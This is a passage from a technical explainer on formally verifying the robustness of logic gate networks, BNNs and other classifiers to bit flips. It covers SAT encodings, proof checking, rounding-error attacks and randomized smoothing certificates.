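Kresse and colleagues applied the idea to logic gate networks in 2025. Once trained, these networks consist of two-input gates, so the formula can represent them exactly. During training, each unit holds a probability for each of the 16 possible gates and outputs a weighted mixture of smooth versions of them. AND, for example, becomes the product a · b, which equals the usual AND when both inputs are 0 or 1. After training, each unit keeps only its most probable gate. The solver checks this final circuit, whose answers can differ slightly from those of the smooth network.

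The formula contains two copies of the circuit, one for each input. Further clauses require the inputs to be within the permitted distance of each other, the first copy to be confident and the second to output a different class. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no change within that distance can alter a confident answer on any input.

Closeness has a special meaning here. Categories must be the same in both inputs, while each numerical feature's thermometer rows may differ by at most ε bits. For two proper rows u and v, this needs no counter, only the clauses

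(¬vᵢ₊ε ∨ uᵢ) and (¬uᵢ₊ε ∨ vᵢ) for every i.

Such a bound limits the change in each feature, not the total number of flips. A proof for ε still covers any ε flips among the numerical bits that leave valid thermometer encodings, but not a change of category.

The formula also has to compare votes. Kresse and colleagues use a sorting network, which moves all the 1s to the front, as a cardinality network does. Its comparators each take two bits and output their OR first and their AND second. In the sorted rows, class c leads class d by at least m votes exactly when c's row has a 1 at position m and, for every 1 at position i in d's row, c's row has a 1 at position i + m.

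This tally can take more clauses than the network itself. In a network with two classes and three layers of 256 gates, the gates in both copies need at most 6,144 clauses. Each class has 128 output bits, and a standard sorting network for 128 bits has 1,471 comparators with six clauses each. Sorting the outputs of both classes in both copies therefore takes about 35,000 clauses.

Each formula tests one threshold. If a threshold is safe, so is every higher one, because fewer inputs count as confident. A binary search can therefore find the smallest safe threshold. Athavale and colleagues had already done this for ReLU networks. With 128 possible leads, the search takes about seven solver calls.

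The same formula can test fairness if it requires the two inputs to differ in one sensitive category, such as sex, while their other features stay close. A counterexample is then a pair of similar people who get different decisions, at least one of which is made with high confidence.

### Tabular data and high thresholds

The experiments used five tabular benchmark datasets, including a new variant with five classes. The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates, and the SAT solver Kissat had up to eight hours. Kresse and colleagues conclude that logic gate networks are easy to verify and still predict well. Verifying networks of this size is an advance on verifying 15 ReLUs, though a gate computes much less than a ReLU neuron, which weighs all its inputs. The largest networks had about 900 gates, far fewer than the 16,000 in the MNIST network of Mommen and colleagues.

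A threshold's usefulness depends on the share of real inputs that reach it. If the smallest safe threshold is 95% confidence and only a tenth of loan applications reach it, the proof does not cover the other nine tenths. Some of those may still be robust, because the threshold depends on the most fragile confident input anywhere in the input space, which may be a combination of features that no applicant has. A local check can still determine whether an individual application below the threshold is robust.

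Confidence percentages are also hard to compare between networks. Logic gate networks usually divide the votes by a constant before applying softmax. With two classes and a lead of ten votes, dividing by 10 gives 73% confidence, while dividing by 2 gives 99.3%. The constant doesn't affect the trained circuit's classes, how many flips it takes to change them, or the share of test inputs above the threshold, so that share is the better figure to compare.

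### When both answers must be confident

In 2026, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues argued in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that the 2024 definition is too strict because it counts a confident answer as unsafe even if the changed answer has low confidence. Their symmetric version forbids a different class only when the classifier is confident about both inputs.

In the five-bit example, a lead of 3 is now safe for two flips as well as one, because inputs of opposite classes that both have that lead are at least three flips apart. A lead of 5 is safe for up to four flips. But two flips can still turn 11110, which has a lead of 3 for class 1, into 11000, which has a lead of 1 for class 0. The symmetric guarantee is therefore useful only if low-confidence answers are treated differently, such as by having a person review them. An attacker could still overwhelm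 the reviewers by making many inputs uncertain.

Their tool, TwoSafe, checks ReLU networks with up to 561 inputs and either one layer of up to 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50. It bounds how far apart the outputs for two nearby inputs can get by tracking the difference between the two computations through the layers, instead of bounding each output separately. The bounds always contain the true values but may be wider than necessary. In the paper's small example of the underlying technique, the method bounds an output between 0 and 3, although its true maximum is 2. A failed proof therefore doesn't imply that a counterexample exists, whereas a SAT solver that returns "satisfiable" for a logic gate network supplies one.

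### Larger gate networks in 2026

Much of the 2026 research on logic gate networks concerns their size and training. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) deals with adding layers, and *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) with convolutional versions, which apply small trees of gates across an image. A tree of depth two has three gates and reads four bits, so its SAT encoding needs at most 12 clauses at each position.

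Local checks should scale further than global ones on such networks because they need only one copy of the circuit and the original input is known. A gate can be affected only if a path connects it to a bit that may flip. With few flips, most gates in a convolutional network keep their values, although the solver can't identify them in advance. The flip-bit formula applies unchanged.

*Polynomial Surrogate Training for Differentiable Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (2026) extends the gates to three values and says that gate-based networks make formal verification possible. A SAT solver would need two bits for each three-valued signal. The truth table of a two-input gate would grow from four rows to nine. Its encoding would grow from at most four clauses to at most 18, plus one clause per signal to exclude the unused bit pattern.

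## What a verdict of "robust" guarantees

A solver's "unsatisfiable" is a statement about one classifier f, one input x and one limit k. If e is a row of flip bits and x ⊕ e is the input after those flips, then

f(x ⊕ e) = f(x) for every e with at most k ones.

An attacker can't change the class with at most k flips by any method, even with knowledge of every rule in the classifier and unlimited computing time, because no such set of flips exists. The verdict doesn't cover k + 1 flips or any other input, and retraining the classifier or even changing a single threshold requires a new check.

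### Stable but wrong

The formula doesn't include the correct class, so a proof of robustness may only show that the classifier keeps making the same error when bits are flipped. The 184 of 200 digits that Przybysz and colleagues found 1-robust may include some that the classifier got wrong.

The correct class can also change within k flips. Adding "not" to "I would recommend this film" takes one flip and reverses the meaning. A classifier that is 1-robust at the original review gives both versions the same class, so it must be wrong about one of them.

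Robustness is desirable only up to a limit. Suppose two images have different correct classes and differ in D pixels. If a classifier gets both right and is k-robust at both, the Hamming balls of radius k around them can't overlap, because the classifier would have to assign two classes to any image in both balls. So k must be less than D/2. For example, if nine extra pixels turn a 1 into a clear 7, no classifier can get both images right and be 5-robust at both. A solver can't determine how many flips leave the meaning of an input intact, so a person has to decide.

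### What a flip costs an attacker

Hamming distance counts every bit flip equally, but in real changes some bits usually flip more easily than others. If grey values up to 127 become 0, brightening a scanned page by eight levels flips every pixel between 120 and 127. If a digit has twelve such pixels, a change that nobody would notice flips twelve bits, and a proof of robustness to five flips doesn't cover it.

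Brightness on its own is easy to check because a single number controls all the pixels. Shifts of up to eight whole levels in either direction give only 17 images to try. To also allow a few arbitrary bit flips, one can run the solver once around each of these images, each time searching for an input whose class differs from that of the original image.

When each bit records whether a word is present, a change to the text can take fewer or more flips than edits. Deleting every occurrence of a word that appears seven times takes seven edits but one flip, while replacing a word with a synonym is one edit but usually takes two flips. Rearranging the words takes no flips. The classifier therefore gives the same output for "good, not bad" and "bad, not good", and the robustness check can't detect this problem at any flip limit.

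If the costs are known, the formula can include them. With a whole-number cost cᵢ for flipping bit i and a budget B, the limit becomes

c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + cₙeₙ ≤ B.

A pseudo-Boolean solver accepts this inequality as it is. For a SAT solver, the sequential counter needs a small change so that the running total rises by cᵢ instead of 1 when bit i flips.

An attacker can flip some bits in only one direction. Many detectors of Android malware describe an app by a row of bits, each recording whether the app has a certain feature, such as a requested permission or a declared component. An attacker can easily request a permission that the app never uses, but removing one that the code needs may break the app. In *Adversarial Examples for Malware Detection* (2017), Kathrin Grosse and colleagues therefore only added entries to the app's manifest, the file that declares these features. With at most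 20 additions per app, they got 63% of the malware samples past a neural network.

Adding the clause (¬eᵢ) for every bit that is 1 in the original app expresses this in the formula. The restriction can greatly increase the radius. For the toy detector (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄) and the malicious app 1100, the radius is 1, because removing either feature makes the app look harmless. With additions only, the radius is infinite, since extra 1s can never switch off an AND gate that has no negated inputs. The same holds for any detector in which turning a bit on can only make an app look more suspicious. These clauses are justified only if the attacker cannot remove features, but a programmer who rewrites the malware so that it no longer needs a permission can remove that feature.

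### From a sample to a percentage

A result such as 184 robust images out of 200 is exact for those 200 images but only an estimate of the share of robust images from the same source. If the 200 are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 87% to 95%. Even if all 200 had been robust, up to 1.5% of images from that source could still fail, at the same confidence level.

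Timeouts make the share of robust images more uncertain. With the smallest digit model of Przybysz and colleagues and three flips, the solver found 45 images robust and 117 not robust, and timed out on the other 38. The robust share of the sample is therefore between 22.5% and 41.5%, and sampling error widens this range to about 17% to 48%. Leaving out the 38 images would give 28%, with a misleadingly narrow interval of 21% to 35%.

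### Flips in stored parameters

"Robust to bit flips" can also refer to flips in the memory that holds the classifier. The Rowhammer attack, for instance, reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A proof about input flips doesn't cover this, because it applies only to the unaltered classifier.

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks networks that store each parameter as a small whole number. In an 8-bit parameter, flipping the top bit turns 85 into −43. The paper's tool, BFAVerifier, first computes bounds on the outputs that cover all possible flips, then uses integer programming where the bounds are too loose. It was tested on six small 8-bit networks with 20 digit images each, leaving the images unchanged and allowing one flipped bit in one parameter. For three of the networks,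 a single flip could change the class of every image. For two others, no flip could change any. In one of the vulnerable networks, the tool had proved 99.7% of the parameters safe, but an attack can still succeed by flipping a bit in just one of the others.

Random faults are much less dangerous than chosen ones. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, randomly flipped stored bits in networks made of lookup tables, which generalise logic gates to more inputs. With 10% of the bits flipped, accuracy fell by about 2%, while networks with weights, including BNNs, had fallen to chance accuracy. A six-input table has 64 entries, and flipping one changes the table's output only when the inputs select that entry, whereas a flipped weight in a BNN changes the neuron's sum whenever its input is 1.

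The 2% figure doesn't apply to an attacker who picks the bits. In a logic gate network, each gate in the last layer supplies one vote, and its output for a given image comes from one entry of its truth table. Flipping that entry reverses the vote, so eleven flips overturn a lead of ten votes, and fewer may be enough in earlier layers. Checking whether any single flip changes the result for a given image needs no solver. Only one entry per gate matters, so a network of 16,000 gates takes 16,000 runs.

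### Does the formula match the classifier?

The guarantee depends on the steps around the solver. One program turns the real input into bits, another writes the formula, and a third runs the classifier in use. If the finished product's preprocessing uses a different cut-off from the one in the test, for instance, the classifier receives a different x and the test result doesn't apply to it.

If an error in the formula adds solutions, the solver can report attacks that don't work, but running the classifier on them exposes the problem. The misplaced negation in the printed Tsetlin formula is an error of this kind. If an error removes solutions, the solver can report "unsatisfiable" for an input that isn't robust, with no sign that anything is wrong.

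Random testing catches many such errors. Each test sets all the flip bits to random values, removes the constraint requiring a different class, and compares the formula's output with the program's. The inputs determine every gate, so the solver has almost no searching to do and running thousands of tests is practical. They can still miss an error that appears only on rare inputs.

A stronger remedy is to prove the translation correct. *PBLean* (2026), which describes a tool for importing solver proofs into the proof assistant Lean, cites two examples from mathematics: a set of verified encoders for graph problems, and a Lean proof that a geometry problem was correctly reduced to SAT. One can also log how a sequential counter follows from its cardinality constraint, so that a checker covers that step too. Yang and colleagues avoid the step for BNNs because their solver and checker both read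 each neuron as a single line of input, but someone still has to make sure that those lines describe the right network.

### Proofs that no attack exists

A solver's proof of unsatisfiability consists mostly of the clauses it learned, in order, and ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. A separate checker tests each clause by assuming it is false and applying unit propagation. If that produces a conflict, the clause follows from the earlier ones. This test is called reverse unit propagation (RUP).

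For (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄) at 1111 with a limit of one flip, the whole proof has two lines:

1. (¬t(2, 1)), meaning that neither of the first two bits flips
2. the empty clause

To check line 1, the checker assumes that t(2, 1) is true. The limit ¬t(4, 2) then makes both e₃ and e₄ false, which contradicts (e₃ ∨ e₄). To check line 2, the checker adds line 1 to the formula. Now e₁ and e₂ must be false, which contradicts (e₁ ∨ e₂). The checker makes no decisions and doesn't need any information about how the solver found line 1.

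The DRAT format also lets a proof delete clauses it no longer needs, and lets certain steps add clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as they can't turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. A DRAT checker has to search for the clauses that propagate. The LRAT format lists them with each step, so the checker only has to follow the list. This makes the checker small enough to verify formally, and also fast. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking an LRAT proof now takes less time than finding it with CaDiCaL, a leading solver.

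SAT solvers now routinely produce proofs. The rules in SAT Competition's *Output Format* require every solver in the main track to write one, and the organisers provide formally verified checkers. One of the accepted formats is VeriPB, which can also express the counting arguments of pseudo-Boolean solvers. Its developers have since completely rewritten the checker and introduced a new version of the format, according to the rules of the PB26 competition (2026).

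Checking can take longer than solving. Yang and colleagues compared three solvers on 125 unsatisfiable questions about BNNs, with a limit of 500 seconds:

| Solver and input | Solved | Solved and proof checked |
|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL, clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat, pseudo-Boolean inequalities | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN, whole neurons | 125 | 124 |

RoundingSat found answers nearly as well as the third solver, but its checker ran out of time on almost half of the proofs. The third solver, which Yang and colleagues built, has a special proof step for neurons. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true, and its output is known to be 0. Then x₁ and x₃ can't both be true, so the proof gives the clause (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) in one line, which the checker confirms by counting.

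A proof checker can also have bugs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports errors that could let a false result through in three proof checkers, including the widely used drat-trim, and wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from several solvers, including z3. Philipp had AI agents write new checkers with machine-checked proofs of their correctness, then tested the checkers by planting faults in them. In an early version, swapping two exit commands produced a checker that still passed formal verification but printed "verified" for every proof it rejected, because the correctness proof didn't yet cover the part of the program that printed the message. Philipp therefore lists everything that users still have to trust, such as the compiler and the code that reads input files.

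Very large proofs are also hard to store. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) presents a tool that checks the proof while the solver is still writing it. The tool produces a Lean theorem that other Lean proofs can use, such as one about the encoding. On a 276-megabyte proof, it needed about 15 times as much processor time as the fastest verified checker in the comparison.

Checkers for ordinary neural networks are further behind, and Yang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no fully verified proof checker existed. VNN-COMP, the annual competition, relies on penalties instead. Under the rules described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout 0 and a wrong answer −150. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample.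 If every tool wrongly reports a network as robust, there is no counterexample to run and the error goes unnoticed.

### Rounding in the deployed program

A correct proof can still fail to apply to the program that actually runs. Most checkers for ordinary networks assume exact real numbers, but computers round after every step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In double precision with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

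Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to attack such guarantees. They took an image that a checker had declared robust and dimmed it until it only just passed the check. Then they had the checker find the permitted change that came closest to altering the class, and added random changes of about a ten-millionth of the pixel range until rounding errors altered it. They tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing the same convolutions. Of the 320 combinations, 82 gave an adversarial image that the checker had ruled out, and every implementation failed at least once. The fastest kind of convolution, which also rounds the most, failed in 32 of its 64 cases. These rates apply to images deliberately moved to the edge of robustness, so they don't show how often a certificate for an ordinary photograph is wrong.

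The gap can be much wider if the attacker also supplies the network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with a hidden part whose output depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. Such a network appears robust in the checker's calculation but gives wrong outputs on the machine that runs it. Every checker they tested wrongly verified such networks as robust, including those that account for their own rounding errors.

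Logic gates and vote counts avoid rounding errors because they use whole numbers small enough to add exactly in any order. Jia and Rinard give this as a main reason for preferring BNNs. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* describes its encoding as exact, meaning that a property holds for the formula if and only if it holds for the network.

The guarantee has a gap if the deployed BNN carries out batch normalization with real numbers. The formula uses a whole-number threshold D for each neuron, while the program computes z and tests whether it is at least 0, so rounding could give the wrong sign when z is very close to 0. The simplest solution is to deploy the thresholds themselves. Otherwise, one can test each neuron completely, provided the program adds up the weighted bits before it brings in any other constants. A neuron with 784 inputs has only 785 possible numbers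 of agreements, so it is enough to run the program's normalization step on each and check the result against D. The class scores in the last layer need a similar test.

### Randomized smoothing

When a classifier is too large for a solver to check, one can change the classifier instead. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each and outputs the most common class. Researchers first developed it mainly for small changes to real numbers. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Guang-He Lee et al., 2019) extended it to discrete inputs.

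With bits, the noise flips each one independently with some probability p below ½. Suppose a noisy copy of x gets class A with probability P. An attacker who flips k bits of x changes how likely each noisy copy is, but by a factor of at most ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The other classes together had probability 1 − P, so after the attack they have at most (1 − P) · ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. If this is below ½, class A still has a majority. So k flips can't change the smoothed class if

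P > 1 − ½ · (p/(1 − p))ᵏ.

This bound is too cautious for larger k, because not every noisy copy can become more likely by the maximum factor at once. Lee and colleagues calculate the exact worst case. For p = 0.2, the required values of P are:

| Flips | Simple bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 99.22% | 99.22% |
| 4 | 99.80% | 99.28% |
| 5 | 99.95% | 99.70% |

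In practice, P must be estimated from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get class A, then P is above 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which is enough to certify robustness to four flips. With 10,000 unanimous copies, it is enough for six. At a million runs per second, 1,000 copies take a millisecond, and the calculation doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside. But each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Some tools for ordinary networks have a similar trade-off. Kaulen and colleagues list one, NNV, with a statistical method that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

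The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original. For the four-bit classifier at 1111 with p = 0.1, noisy copies get class 1 with probability 96.4%. Certifying robustness to one flip requires 94.4%, so smoothing succeeds. With p = 0.2, the probability is 87.04%, just below the required 87.5%, even though the smoothed classifier withstands any single flip there. The method cannot certify this because it uses only P and must allow for the worst classifier with that value. A solver works with the actual formula, so with enough time it can prove anything that is true of it.

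Noise also lowers accuracy. At p = 0.2, a noisy MNIST digit has about 157 wrong pixels, and the original classifier must still recognise it. The problem is worse for film reviews, because a review with 100 different words from the 5,000-word list would gain about 980 random ones. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski et al., 2020) therefore uses one probability for turning 1s into 0s and a much smaller one for turning 0s into 1s. Its certificates give separate limits for added and deleted bits, which also suits malware features that an attacker can only add.

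In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2020), Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi use a classifier that receives only a small random selection of pixels at a time and chooses the class by a vote over many selections. An attacker who changes a few pixels affects only the selections that include at least one of them. For more than half of the MNIST test images, Levine and Feizi certified that no change to eight pixels alters the class. The SAT checks of Tsetlin machines had certified no digits against five flipped pixels.
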